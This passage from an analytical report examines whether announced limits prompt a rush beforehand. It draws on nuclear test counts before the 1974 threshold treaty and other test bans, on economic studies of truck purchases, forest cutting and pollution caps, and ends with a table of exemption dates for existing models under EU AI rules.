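Soviet tests are harder to count because the Soviet Union gave most of its weapon tests no public name, and many of the yields in published lists are unofficial estimates. These lists suggest that five tests were well above 150 kt, all on Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago.

| Date | Place on Novaya Zemlya | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 1974 | Southern area, shaft | 2.3 Mt |
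| 23 August 1975 | Matochkin Shar, tunnel | 1.1 Mt |
| 18 October 1975 | Southern area, shaft | 600 kt |
| 18 October 1975 | Southern area, second shaft | 600 kt |
| 21 October 1975 | Matochkin Shar, tunnel | 1.3 Mt |

*Soviet tests above 150 kt, 3 July 1974 to 31 March 1976.*

An explosion at Matochkin Shar on 29 August 1974 was probably a sixth. The lists give no yield for three other tests in 1975 and early 1976, but these are unlikely to change the count. They took place in tunnels in Kazakhstan, and the known yields from those tunnels in those years did not exceed 55 kt.

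Five or six tests in 21 months is about three a year. Timerbaev's figure of 18 for 1969 to 1973 is 3.6 a year, so the Soviet rate stayed level or fell slightly. The climate could explain why three of the five tests in the table were bunched into four days in October 1975. Khalturin and colleagues, in a history of the Novaya Zemlya test site, describe stable snow and sea ice from October to the middle of June, with an average temperature of −15 °C between December and March. Late summer and autumn were the practical season for large tests there. The lead time included two such seasons, the second of which ended months before 31 March 1976.

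The autumn of 1975 was therefore the Soviet Union's last convenient chance to test at high yields, and it tested at roughly its normal pace. If it had wanted a rush on the American scale, one would expect to see it then. Khalturin and colleagues count six underground tests in the southern area between 1972 and 1975 and none afterwards, which is consistent with the Soviet Union having reserved that area for the high yields it then gave up.

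Judging by the number of explosions, the Soviet Union carried on testing as before, but these figures could still hide a modest acceleration. Soviet testers often set off several devices at once, and the four explosions of 1975 in the table involved 16 devices in total. They may have used the last season to try more designs in each explosion rather than carry out more explosions. It is impossible to tell without knowing how many devices they fired together in earlier years and what the smaller ones were for.

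Before the treaty, the United States had tested above 150 kt less often than the Soviet Union, but it carried out at least twice as many such tests while they remained lawful. Nixon had expected the opposite, telling his advisers that the Soviets would make fuller use of an agreement. The Soviet Union may have had less reason to hurry, since both Timerbaev and Kissinger's staff believed that it had already tested its largest warheads. If so, its restraint is weak evidence of how it would have behaved with important designs unfinished.

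### From the deadline to 1990

On 31 March 1976 the treaty was still unratified, and the White House gave only an assurance that it had no plans for larger tests "for the immediate future". The United States gave up very little by saying this. American testers had carried out seven large explosions in the preceding quarter, and Ford had just approved a programme that ran until the end of September, so the administration knew what it intended to test in the coming months. The same statement in July 1974 would have ruled out all twelve of the tests that the government went on to carry out.

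The administration had already begun to work out how to test under the limit. In the memorandum on Anvil II, Ford asked for procedures for future devices with a design yield of exactly 150 kt, including ways to reduce the chance that they would exceed the threshold. Later in 1976 Brent Scowcroft, Ford's national security adviser, confirmed in *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding* that the United States would test at design yields up to 150 kt.

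This policy used the treaty's full allowance. If yields are as likely to be above the predicted value as below it, a device designed for 150 kt has about an even chance of exceeding that limit. The understanding on slight, unintended breaches was therefore useful to the designers. Scowcroft told the American ambassador in Moscow to confirm the understanding with the Soviet government, but not to commit the United States to any figure for how large a slight breach could be.

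The policy ended full-yield testing of designs above 150 kt. The United States could still build the designs it had already tested, but it could test a new higher-yield warhead only in a version that released no more than 150 kt. Designers would have to infer the warhead's full-yield performance from calculations and earlier tests. This would have made the measurements of 1975 and 1976 more valuable, since nobody could lawfully repeat them once the treaty was in force.

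Both governments kept broadly to the limit for the next fourteen years on the basis of their announcements. The U.S. Department of Energy lists no American test above the limit for more than five years after March 1976. It gives few exact yields, one of which is 140 kt for a test named Hearts in September 1979. The list is weaker evidence than it seems, because from the summer of 1976 the department used a range of 20 to 150 kt instead of 20 to 200 kt. A slight breach would therefore be visible only if the department gave an exact figure.

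The largest Soviet test of the year fell abruptly, from an estimated 1.3 Mt in 1975 to about 130 kt in 1976 and about 120 kt in 1977. The Soviet Union was still testing close to the limit a decade later. *Nuclear contamination sources in surface air of Finnish Lapland in 1965–2011* gives a yield of 150 kt for a test on Novaya Zemlya on 2 August 1987. Monitors in Finland detected radioactivity that leaked from that test.

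Observance may not have been perfect. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, though the charge rested on seismic estimates that many seismologists thought too high. *Soviet Union's Nuclear Tests*, a summary on atomicarchive.com, gives maximum yields of 180 kt for 1976 to 1980 and 880 kt for 1981 to 1985. The first figure could be a slight breach or an ordinary error of estimation. The second is far too large for either, but the summary gives no date or explanation for it and includes peaceful explosions, so the figure may combine several devices. It is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence of a large secret test.

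The Senate approved ratification on 25 September 1990, as Norris and Cochran note, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, and the United States stopped testing in 1992.

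## Did other limits on nuclear testing set off a rush?

Governments hurried to test before some limits but not others. The United States tested far faster than usual in the ten weeks before a moratorium began in 1958, and France ended a long pause to fit in six tests before the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union rushed before the Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect in 1963. A 1992 American law allowed 15 more tests over four years, but the government carried out none.

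The table compares these episodes. The 1996 treaty has never entered into force, so its lead time here ends on 24 September 1996, when it opened for signature. The lead time starts on 11 May 1995, when members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed that negotiators should finish a complete test ban by the end of 1996.

| Limit | Country | Lead time | Tests in the lead time | Tests before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
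| Moratorium of 1958 | United States | 22 August to 31 October 1958 (10 weeks) | 40 | 37 in the previous 33 weeks |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | United States and Soviet Union | 5 August to 10 October 1963 (9 weeks) | None of the kinds it banned | None of these kinds since December 1962 |
| American law of 1992 | United States | 2 October 1992 to 30 September 1996 (4 years) | None, out of 15 allowed | 6 in the previous nine months |
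| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | France | 11 May 1995 to 24 September 1996 (16 months) | 6 | None since July 1991 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | China | The same 16 months | 4 | 5 from 1992 to 1994 |

*Lead times and tests for four limits on nuclear testing.*

### The moratorium of 1958

In January 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower's National Security Council ordered a study of what the United States and the Soviet Union would each lose if all testing stopped "at specific future dates". The physicist Hans Bethe led the study group, which included members from the weapons laboratories, the Defense Department, the AEC and the CIA. The President's Science Advisory Committee (1958) sent the group's report to the White House in March. In it, the group called it undesirable to stop before the end of Hardtack, a series of tests due to begin in the Pacific in April. Censors have removed most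 of the findings, including any estimate of how the losses varied by date.

According to *Battlefield of the Cold War*, an official history of the Nevada Test Site (Fehner and Gosling, 2006), the committee advised Eisenhower in April to stop testing after Hardtack. It thought a ban would preserve the American lead in weapons technology. As in 1974, officials were choosing a date to suit tests they had already planned.

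Eisenhower complained in 1957 that Hardtack was too big, and the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, promised to limit it to essential tests. In January 1958 the plan included 25 tests. That spring the laboratories and the armed forces realised that they might soon lose the chance to test, and asked for more tests. Eisenhower approved seven additions in June, and the series ended in August with 35 tests.

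On 22 August Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open. Six days later the AEC asked him to approve 16 tests in Nevada before the halt began. Its new chairman, John McCone, asked five times to change the list, and Eisenhower approved the last changes on 29 October. By the deadline the United States had carried out 37 tests in Nevada, more than twice the number in the August request, including four on 22 October and four on 30 October. One more device hung from a balloon throughout the last day, but officials held off because the weather might have carried a damaging shock wave to Las Vegas, and they cancelled the test at midnight.

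Including three secret tests high above the South Atlantic, the United States carried out 40 tests in the ten weeks, or about four a week, up from just over one a week earlier in the year. This comparison understates the rush, since the earlier figure includes the tests that the laboratories had added to Hardtack because they expected a halt.

Most of the Nevada explosions were small. Eighteen were safety tests, which check that a warhead will not produce a nuclear explosion if an accident sets off its conventional explosive. Of the other 19, 11 were below 1 kt and the largest was 22 kt. The United States rushed in 1958 by testing more often, rather than at higher yields as in 1974–76. Both times it carried out the kind of tests that the coming limit would forbid, and the 1958 limit would forbid all nuclear tests.

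The rush gave the laboratories enough data to keep them busy for a year or two, but it also revealed problems that they had no time to fix. Designers concluded from the safety tests that four types of weapon in or near the stockpile might produce a nuclear explosion in an accident, and the armed forces halted production of several. By then the moratorium had begun, but Eisenhower decided that experiments with almost no nuclear yield did not count as weapon tests, and Los Alamos carried out 35 of them to investigate the problem. A deadline can therefore leave testers with new questions and a reason to look for exceptions.

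The Soviet Union hurried too. It had announced its own halt in March, just after finishing a long series of tests, but it tested again that autumn. Burr and Montford report in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003) that all three nuclear powers, including Britain, held last-minute tests in September and October. Soviet testers missed the deadline and set off two more devices on 1 and 3 November, to Eisenhower's dismay.

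### The treaty of 1963 and Moorer's claim

The test dates do not support Admiral Moorer's warning to Nixon in June 1974 that the Soviet Union had "surged forward" to finish its testing before the Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the treaty, which banned all but underground tests, on 5 August 1963, and it entered into force on 10 October. The last Soviet test in the atmosphere was on 25 December 1962, more than seven months before the signing. The last American nuclear explosion in the atmosphere was on 4 November 1962.

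Moorer may have been thinking of the enormous Soviet tests of 1961 and 1962. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961 and, by Fehner and Gosling's count, carried out 50 atmospheric tests in 60 days, including one of 50 Mt. Burr and Montford count more than 200 tests by the United States and the Soviet Union combined in those two years.

It seems unlikely that the Soviet Union was racing to test before a treaty, because its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rejected outright any ban that exempted underground tests until late spring 1963. Still, the United States had proposed such a ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, so Soviet leaders could have foreseen one and decided to complete their largest tests first.

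Other explanations fit the timing better. Burr and Montford mention pressure from the Soviet military and the Berlin crisis, while Fehner and Gosling describe the 1962 Soviet series as a response to American tests in the Pacific. Work had also built up during nearly three years without testing. The State Department's *Paper Prepared by the Special Coordination Committee Working Group on Nuclear Testing*, written under President Jimmy Carter, calls the 1961 Soviet programme "intensive" and "well-planned", which suggests that the Soviets had prepared it during the moratorium. The American programme had declined so far that more than a year passed before it produced a significant test of a new design. The burst of testing in 1961 therefore looks more like a result of the moratorium ending than a rush to test before a new limit.

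Moorer could also have confused 1963 with 1958, when the Soviet Union did test up to and beyond a deadline. Nobody corrected him in the minutes the State Department published. His mistake can't have caused the American rush, because Nixon had already ordered it, but it made the rush look like a sensible precaution.

Both countries had several reasons not to hurry in the summer of 1963. They had just completed their largest series of atmospheric tests. On 10 June, two months before the signing, President John F. Kennedy promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Most importantly, the treaty allowed underground tests, so a laboratory that missed its chance to test a design in the air could usually test it underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty only on conditions that included continued testing, and the United States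 carried out 713 tests in Nevada between August 1963 and September 1992.

### The American law of 1992

The 1992 law was unusual in combining an immediate pause, a transitional quota and a final deadline. Senator Mark Hatfield proposed it as an amendment to a spending bill. The version printed in the Congressional Record that August banned all tests before 1 July 1993. It then allowed the government up to five tests in each of three reporting periods, for a maximum of 15, and banned all tests after 30 September 1996.

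The amendment also restricted what the tests were for. With two exceptions, the government could test only warheads in which it had installed a modern safety feature, such as an explosive that is very hard to set off by accident or a plutonium core that can withstand fire. The first allowed one test of a weapon's reliability in each period, if the president certified that it was vital to national security and Congress did not object within 60 days. The second allowed Britain one test in each period, which counted towards the American limit. Each year the president had to send Congress a schedule of planned tests and then wait 90 days, during which Congress could reject it.

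President George H. W. Bush signed the bill on 2 October 1992. The final version kept the quota and the end date but would lift the ban if another country tested after 30 September 1996.

The quota of five tests per period would have let the laboratories continue at much the same pace, with less freedom to choose the purpose of each test. Senator Bennett Johnston, who worried about the safety of older warheads, told the Senate that the government planned four or five tests that year, all but perhaps one of them for safety. The laboratories could have held some of the 15 permitted tests earlier, but could not have exceeded that total.

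The United States used none of its quota of tests. Its last test, Divider, on 23 September 1992, is the final entry in the Department of Energy's official list. President Bill Clinton extended the pause in July 1993, just as the quota became available, and renewed it until the final deadline had passed. There is also no clear sign of a rush before the pause. The United States carried out six tests in the first nine months of 1992. Two were in the last two weeks of that period, too few to distinguish a rush from ordinary scheduling.

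The order of events probably mattered as much as the number of tests. In 1958 and 1974 the laboratories were already testing and could continue until the deadline. In 1993 they had not tested for nine months, and a new president would have had to send Congress a plan and restart testing in public. The Soviet Union had also collapsed, so the armed forces had less need for new warheads. No one can say whether Clinton would have stopped a programme that was still running.

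### France and China in 1995 and 1996

France had not tested since July 1991. In June 1995, a month after taking office, President Jacques Chirac announced it would carry out up to eight tests by the end of May 1996 and then sign a complete ban. He said France needed the tests to check the safety and reliability of its weapons and to collect data for simulating explosions on computers. The simulations would let it maintain its weapons once it could no longer test them.

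France carried out six tests between 5 September 1995 and 27 January 1996, as many in five months as in the whole of 1991. Chirac then ended the series early, after protests around the world. The tests fit the definition of a pre-deadline rush well, since the government set a fixed programme and tied its end to the coming treaty. But the change of president also mattered. Chirac's predecessor, François Mitterrand, had paused testing in 1992 and refused to resume it, so the approaching ban might not have led to any French tests if he had stayed in office.

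China never joined the pause. It tested on 15 May and 17 August 1995 and on 8 June and 29 July 1996, and then announced that it would stop. That is about three tests a year, compared with fewer than two a year from 1992 to 1994. But the 1996 target was agreed only four days before the May 1995 test, so China must have prepared that test well before the agreement. Without it, the rate is just over two a year, which is close to normal. China may have hurried slightly or finished an existing programme on schedule. Both countries signed the treaty in 1996 (National Security Archive, 2013).

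### What the episodes have in common

The length of the lead time does not explain who rushed. The United States carried out 40 tests in ten weeks in 1958, but there were no atmospheric tests in the nine weeks of lead time in 1963 and no tests at all in the four years after the 1992 law.

Unfinished work better explains when rushes happened. The American laboratories in 1958 and 1974, and the French in 1995, wanted results that they could get only from tests the limit would forbid. In 1963, by contrast, the American laboratories could move their work underground. A rush also seems to require a government willing to let testing continue. In 1993 the American laboratories still wanted safety tests but did not carry them out.

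An episode under President Carter shows how closely testers link a ban's starting date to their unfinished work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a complete ban and wanted testing to continue during the negotiations, according to their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980). In March 1977 they wanted any such ban to start only after key systems had been tested. In May they gave the Secretary of Defense a list of warhead programmes in order of priority, in case a ban forced the testers to drop some.

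Carter had spoken of an "early and instant" end to testing, and his officials disagreed about what this meant. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to stop as soon as the two sides had settled the main terms. Defense Secretary Harold Brown and the agency that ran the weapons laboratories wanted a year and a half to finish the tests they had planned. Graves remembered asking for the same amount of time in 1974. Carter's negotiations failed, so nobody can know whether another rush would have followed.

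These requests make cause and effect hard to separate. A late date gives testers time to rush, but officials may also choose a late date because they already have many tests to finish, in which case some of the tests would have taken place anyway. The best evidence that a deadline adds tests comes from comparing plans made before and after officials could foresee it, as with the Nevada series of 1958 and the "previously unplanned" tests of 1974.

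There are only five limits to compare, including the 1974 treaty, and they differ in many ways. The 1958 and 1974 limits came during the Cold War, when the superpowers were developing new warheads, and the American law of 1992 came just after it. The cases are also not independent, because the same laboratories took part in several of them and officials such as Moorer based their arguments on their memories of earlier ones. Unfinished work and a willing government fit the pattern, but five cases are too few to establish that they caused it.

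## When does an announced limit make people hurry?

People hurry to beat a limit when obeying it would be a heavy burden, when they can keep what they gain by acting early, and when acting early takes little money or effort. This explanation fits the nuclear cases, but five limits are too few to test it. Economists have studied the same behaviour among truck buyers, forest owners and power companies, where they can compare hundreds of months or plots of land. Their results mostly fit the explanation too, but they also show that some rules slow investment or lead people to comply early.

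### A simple model

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, although one of the studies discussed later uses a simpler version of it. An actor, such as a firm or a government, plans to do something that a coming limit will forbid. Five quantities affect whether it hurries:

- *V* is the value of the act to the actor, here 10 in any unit.
- *W* is the value of its best lawful alternative, here 6. For a weapons laboratory this might be a smaller test.
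- *p* is the probability, as the actor sees it, that the limit will really bind when the date comes. Here it is 0.8, because governments sometimes drop or postpone a limit.
- *g* is the share of V that the actor keeps under the limit if it has acted early. Full grandfathering makes it 1. An exemption that expires, or that restricts how the actor may use what it has, makes it smaller.
- *a* is the extra cost of acting early, here 2. It might consist of overtime, or of replacing a machine that still works.

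An actor that waits gets W if the limit binds and V if it doesn't, so it can expect 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8. An actor that hurries gets gV if the limit binds and V if it doesn't, minus the cost a. With g = 1 it can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 8. The case in which the limit fails adds the same amount to both sums and cancels out. The actor therefore hurries if

p(gV − W) > a

and if the lead time is long enough to finish. With g = 1, the left side is 0.8 × (10 − 6) = 3.2. This exceeds the cost of 2, so the actor hurries. If the exemption lets it keep only 70% of the value, the left side falls to 0.8 × (7 − 6) = 0.8 and the actor waits. The switch comes at g = 0.85, so lawmakers could stop this particular rush without abolishing the exemption.

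Changing the other terms can also stop the actor from hurrying. With g back at 1, the actor would wait if it thought the limit had less than a 50% chance of binding, or if W, the value of its lawful alternative, were more than 7.5. The 1963 treaty left W close to V because laboratories could move their tests underground. The 1974 treaty did not restrict what a government did with a design it had already tested, so g stayed close to 1.

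Lead time has a less regular effect. If it is too short to finish the act, nobody can hurry, however much they would gain. Once it is long enough, extra months do not increase the gain, though they may lower *a* by letting the actor work at a more normal pace. This may be why lead time did not predict which nuclear limits set off a rush.

### When two rivals face the same limit

Now suppose two rivals face the limit, each with g = 0.7, so neither would hurry if it were alone. A side that waits while the other hurries falls behind, and its lawful alternative is worth 4 instead of 6. The table shows what one side can expect in each case.

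| | The other side waits | The other side hurries |
|---|---|---|
| This side waits | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| This side hurries | 5.6 | 5.6 |

*One side's expected payoff, with V = 10, p = 0.8, a = 2 and g = 0.7.*

If each side expects the other to wait, both wait and get 6.8. But a side that expects its rival to hurry does better by hurrying too, getting 5.6 instead of 5.2. If both hurry, both get 5.6, so fear that the other will hurry can cause a race that neither side wants. Admiral Moorer's mistaken story about 1963 could have fed such a fear.

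In this version a mutual promise to wait would hold if each side believed the other, because neither could gain by breaking it. But if being the only one to hurry brought an additional advantage worth more than 1.2, each side would hurry whatever it expected of the other, and both would still get only 5.6. They would then need some way to detect and punish a broken promise.

### Truck buyers before the 2007 engine standards

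In 2001 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency finalised emission standards for heavy diesel trucks, starting with model year 2007. The standards cut permitted emissions of soot and other particles by 90%, and of nitrogen oxides by more than 90%. Operators could keep driving the trucks they already had. *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017) found that truck sales jumped just before the standards took effect and slumped afterwards.

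The EPA expected the standards to add $3,230 to the price of a truck and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs. Manufacturers and industry analysts predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000 on trucks that could cost well over $100,000. These sums correspond to the gap between V and W in the model. Some buyers may also have doubted that the new technology was reliable, which would have widened the gap.

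Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins used monthly American sales of the heaviest class of truck from 1991 to 2015 to estimate how many trucks buyers would normally have bought, given economic output, the oil price, the year and the month. They then compared actual sales with this estimate around July 2007, which they treat as the starting date. Sales were about 4,450 a month higher than expected in the seven months before that date, and about 5,230 a month lower in the seven months after it. The early purchases added nearly a third to average monthly sales of about 14,400.

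The published version of the study, *Anticipation and environmental regulation* (2018), puts the total at 31,164 trucks. It estimates that they caused up to $118 million in environmental damage over their lifetimes, or about $3,800 a truck. The early purchases also pushed some of the oldest and dirtiest trucks off the road, which limited the damage.

It is much more certain that there was a rush than how large it was. The estimated monthly excess rose to about 7,400 when the comparison used six months on each side of the date instead of seven, and fell to about 2,200 when it used five. The oil price rose by two-thirds during 2007, which makes its effect on sales hard to separate from the effect of the standards.

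Other estimates are higher than the researchers' figure of 31,164. Smith and Lockridge (2007), in *2007 Truck Market*, report that industry analysts put the early purchases at about 55,000. NADA, a vehicle dealers' association with an interest in the rules, cites a survey that found 104,077 in 2005 and 2006. Part of the difference comes from timing. Smith and Lockridge wrote in March 2007 that many buyers had already moved purchases from 2007 into 2006, but the researchers' seven-month window opens only in December 2006. The researchers' method also attributes sales that were high throughout 2006 to the year itself, not to early buying. For both reasons, their figure probably misses part of the rush.

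The consultancy ERM (2022), by contrast, found no evidence that engine standards between 2004 and 2014 caused swings in manufacturing jobs. It compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks, an approach Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had considered and rejected because fuel prices and the state of the economy affect the two markets differently. Employment is also an indirect measure of demand, since factories can meet a short burst of orders with overtime.

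Most engine standards have had a weaker effect on sales. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins saw no similarly strong jump around the standards of 1998, 2002 and 2010, and suggest that these standards cost less and relied mostly on technology already available. The evidence for 2002 is mixed, because Lam and Bausell (2007) found that production of heavy trucks in the United States and Canada rose by 20 to 23% in the six months before that deadline.

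Buyers who hurried could gain more than the cost they avoided. Once the standards made new trucks more expensive, operators would buy fewer of them, freight rates would rise, and a truck bought before the deadline would earn more than it would have otherwise. The exempted truck would then be worth more with the limit than without it, so g would exceed 1. In the numerical example, raising g to 1.2 increases the left side from 3.2 to 4.8.

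This extra gain attracts more buyers, whose additional trucks push freight rates down. In Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins's theory, firms keep buying until the low rates just after the purchase cancel out the high rates later. A commercial rush of this kind limits itself, because each firm that hurries makes hurrying less profitable for the others. A military rush may not, because when one of the two rivals above hurries, waiting becomes worse for the other.

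The theory also explains why buyers did not spread their purchases over the six years of lead time. A truck bought years early would be well into its working life before freight rates rose, so buying at the last moment was more profitable.

### Forest owners and the woodpecker

Truck buyers were almost sure that the standards would apply to them. Owners of pine forest in North Carolina faced a less certain restriction, so their case can show how much the probability of a restriction matters.

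The Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to harm an endangered animal, including by damaging its habitat. The red-cockaded woodpecker prefers to nest in pines more than 70 years old. An owner may cut a forest freely if it has no woodpeckers, but may lose that right if a group of them moves in. Guidelines in force from 1985 required owners to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony. Estimates of the timber income lost on 200 acres ranged from $30,000 to $200,000.

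*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) derives a condition for early cutting that is the same as the model above with g = 1. In their version, p is the chance that woodpeckers arrive multiplied by the chance that officials find them. V is the income from felling the trees, W is the income from uses that leave them standing, such as collecting pine needles for garden mulch, and a is the loss from cutting before the best age. Setting g at 1 is reasonable because nobody can make an owner give back timber already sold.

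Lueck and Michael tested this on 1,199 privately owned forest plots, which the U.S. Forest Service surveyed in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. Owners cut about a third of the plots between the surveys. Lueck and Michael measured p by the number of woodpecker colonies near each plot, and controlled for tree age, species, land quality, type of owner and timber value.

A 50-year-old stand with no colonies within 15 miles had a 44.1% chance of being cut during the period. With 171 colonies within that distance, which was typical of the areas where the bird was most common, the chance rose to 50.9%. Owners in those areas also cut their trees about 3.3 years younger than owners near only seven colonies. Lueck and Michael think it more plausible that a few owners changed their plans drastically than that every owner cut slightly early. If one owner in ten switched from cutting at 70 years to cutting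 at 40, the average would be similar. One landowner, Ben Cone, shortened his rotation from 80 years to 40.

They estimate that owners in the southern coastal plain cut between 5,090 and 15,144 acres of mature pine to avoid the restrictions, enough for 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions. That matters for a bird with only a few hundred colonies in the area. Most of the logging near woodpeckers would have happened anyway, however. The number of colonies within five miles had no statistically significant effect on logging, but some of the closest plots may already have been restricted, which would hide early cutting there.

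Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their trees, and to fell whole stands at once. Michael (1998), in an earlier paper also called *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act*, found the effect among timber companies but not among other private owners, who often keep old trees for hunting or scenery.

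The effect also faded. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little early cutting in the 1990s. By then the government had drafted guidelines that roughly halved the area owners had to protect, which would raise W. In 1995 it also introduced Safe Harbor agreements. According to News From The States, an owner who signs one agrees to maintain the number of woodpeckers already present and may, with 60 days' notice, remove the habitat of any that arrive later. This brings p close to zero for the new arrivals. The timing fits the model, although other changes in the 1990s could also explain the decline.

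The woodpecker restriction had no starting date, so these studies show how people react to a threat rather than a deadline. A case closer to an announced limit came in 1999, when regulators in the same state proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands. Within a few months, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual area, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite.

### Announced caps on pollution

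Climate economists have studied the gap between announcing a cap on emissions and applying it. Di Maria, Smulders and van der Werf (2012), in *Absolute abundance and relative scarcity*, modelled an economy that uses fuels with a fixed stock, such as coal. In their model, announcing the cap in advance raises emissions before it takes effect, for two reasons.

The first is the "abundance effect". Fuel owners know they can sell less while the cap applies, so they sell more at other times, including before the cap starts. The second, the "ordering effect", arises when some fuels are cleaner than others. Under a cap, a cleaner fuel is more valuable because it provides more energy for each permitted tonne of pollution, so its owners save it for later and the economy burns the dirtier fuel first.

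An earlier version of the paper, *Absolute Abundance and Relative Scarcity* (2008), applied this reasoning to a cap on carbon dioxide and found that emissions would rise as soon as the government announced the cap. A fuel owner with too much to sell has a reason to sell more right away, whereas truck buyers gained most by waiting until the last moment.

Di Maria and colleagues tested their theory on the part of the American Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 that capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants after a delay. They report that both effects were statistically significant and large enough to matter economically. The theory depends on owners having a stock they intend to sell sooner or later, so it applies less well to activities such as nuclear tests or truck purchases, which people can do less of.

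### Old plants under exemptions

Grandfathering affects behaviour after the deadline as well as before it. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) reviewed research on American rules that are stricter for newer equipment than for older, and found that such rules keep old equipment in use for longer.

A firm usually replaces a machine when the rising cost of maintaining it exceeds what it earns. If a rule makes new machines more expensive but exempts old ones, replacement becomes worthwhile later. The exemption also adds value to the old machine that the firm can't transfer to a new one, which gives it another reason to keep the old one.

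The best-known example is a set of requirements under the Clean Air Act that apply to new power plants but not to existing ones. Stavins reports that Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue found that regulation raised the average age of power plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983. Stanton found that companies ran their older plants harder, because new coal plants had to operate expensive equipment for removing sulphur dioxide. An old plant could lose its exemption if its owner made a major modification that increased emissions, which discouraged some owners from repairing and improving their plants.

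These exemptions did not always increase pollution. Nelson and colleagues mostly found no significant effect of a plant's age on its emissions. Gruenspecht found that the American car standards of 1981 reduced sales of new cars by 2 to 5% over five years, as people kept their old ones. Carbon monoxide emissions rose by about 1% over the first four years, but by 1990 they were 4.5% lower than they would have been without the standards. The exemption gradually lost its effect as the old cars wore out. Stavins expects exemptions to do more harm where equipment lasts for decades and newer versions are much cleaner.

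### Activity moved forward and activity added

A rush may bring activity forward or increase the total, and truck buyers mostly brought their purchases forward. The researchers could not distinguish the size of the rise before the deadline from the size of the fall after it, so buyers seem to have bought about the same number of trucks overall. Sales may also fall after a deadline for other reasons. The survey that NADA cites found a fall of 149,272 trucks in 2007 and 2008, much larger than the preceding rise, but the higher price of new trucks and a weakening economy would also have reduced sales in those years.

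Activity that is only moved earlier can still undermine a limit's purpose. An operator who bought a truck in early 2007 instead of 2008 added no truck to the roads in the long run, but put a dirtier one there in place of a cleaner one. Similarly, an immediate limit would have prevented a large nuclear test that a laboratory moved from 1977 to early 1976. Counting only added activity would therefore understate the harm from the lead time.

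Some activity falls between the two kinds. An owner who cuts a forest at 40 years instead of 80 brings one harvest forward. If later owners do the same, they will harvest the land twice as often and it will never again have old trees.

People do more than they otherwise would when a deadline takes away their chance to wait and see. Someone who may need something in ten years would normally put off the decision, but a coming limit forces them to decide now. Some will act just in case and later find they didn't need to. The exploratory American tests before the 1976 deadline look like decisions of this kind.

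Some rules encourage added activity more directly, by giving firms future rights in proportion to their past activity. Costello and Grainger (2022), in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, study markets in which firms trade rights to pollute or to extract a resource such as fish. They show that firms will produce too much before the market opens if they expect the government to hand out these rights according to past output. The result may be much worse for the environment than no regulation.

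A government can instead base the rights on a period that is already over. Nash points out in *Allocation and Uncertainty* that firms may come to expect this too, and change their behaviour earlier in the hope of qualifying for the rights.

### When people wait or comply early

In the same model, nobody hurries if the lawful alternative is at least as good as what the limit forbids. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins predicted this outcome for later American fuel-efficiency standards for trucks, but did not measure it. The EPA projected that lower fuel bills would repay the higher purchase price within several years and save operators $170 billion over the trucks' lifetimes. A buyer who believed that would have no reason to get an older model before the deadline, and might even wait for a better one.

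Whether people hurry also depends on whether the person deciding profits from acting early. In the national forests of the Pacific Northwest, which a government agency manages, Lueck and Michael found that endangered-species rules reduced logging instead of hastening it. Unlike a private owner, a public manager doesn't keep the income from timber cut early. The nuclear cases differ from the forest case because the governments that agreed to the limits also wanted the test results.

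Lawmakers can also reward early compliance. Stavins mentions that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act set a looser nitrogen oxide standard for firms that adopted it early, which encouraged them to invest sooner. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest giving credits for early compliance with truck standards, or phasing in a standard so that costs never jump on a single date.

Costello and Grainger go further and propose "Reverse-Grandfathering", under which firms still receive their rights for free but no longer gain by producing more beforehand. Instead, they have a reason to hold back even before any regulation exists. In a simulation of nearly 5,000 large fishing firms on the high seas, this left substantially more fish than either ordinary grandfathering or an auction of rights. The simulated market is hypothetical, and the result depends on firms believing years in advance that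 the government will keep its word.

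## How do AI laws and proposals treat models that already exist?

AI laws are generally more lenient toward models released before a rule took effect. The EU gives developers two extra years to meet its general-purpose AI duties for such models, while California and New York require a transparency report only for new or substantially modified models. These exemptions save developers some testing and paperwork. Proposals for a cap on training compute would also leave released models in use. That exemption would be worth far more to developers, because nobody could lawfully train a competing model of the same size.

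How strongly an exemption encourages developers to rush depends on its cutoff date, what they must have done by then, and what ends the exemption.

| Rule | Effective date | Cutoff date | What must happen before the cutoff | What ends the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | Release in the EU | The date 2 August 2027 |
| EU, high-risk systems for listed uses | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | Sale or first use of one unit | A significant change of design |
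| EU, high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | Sale or first use of one unit | A significant change of design |
| EU, marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | Release in the EU | The date 2 December 2026 |
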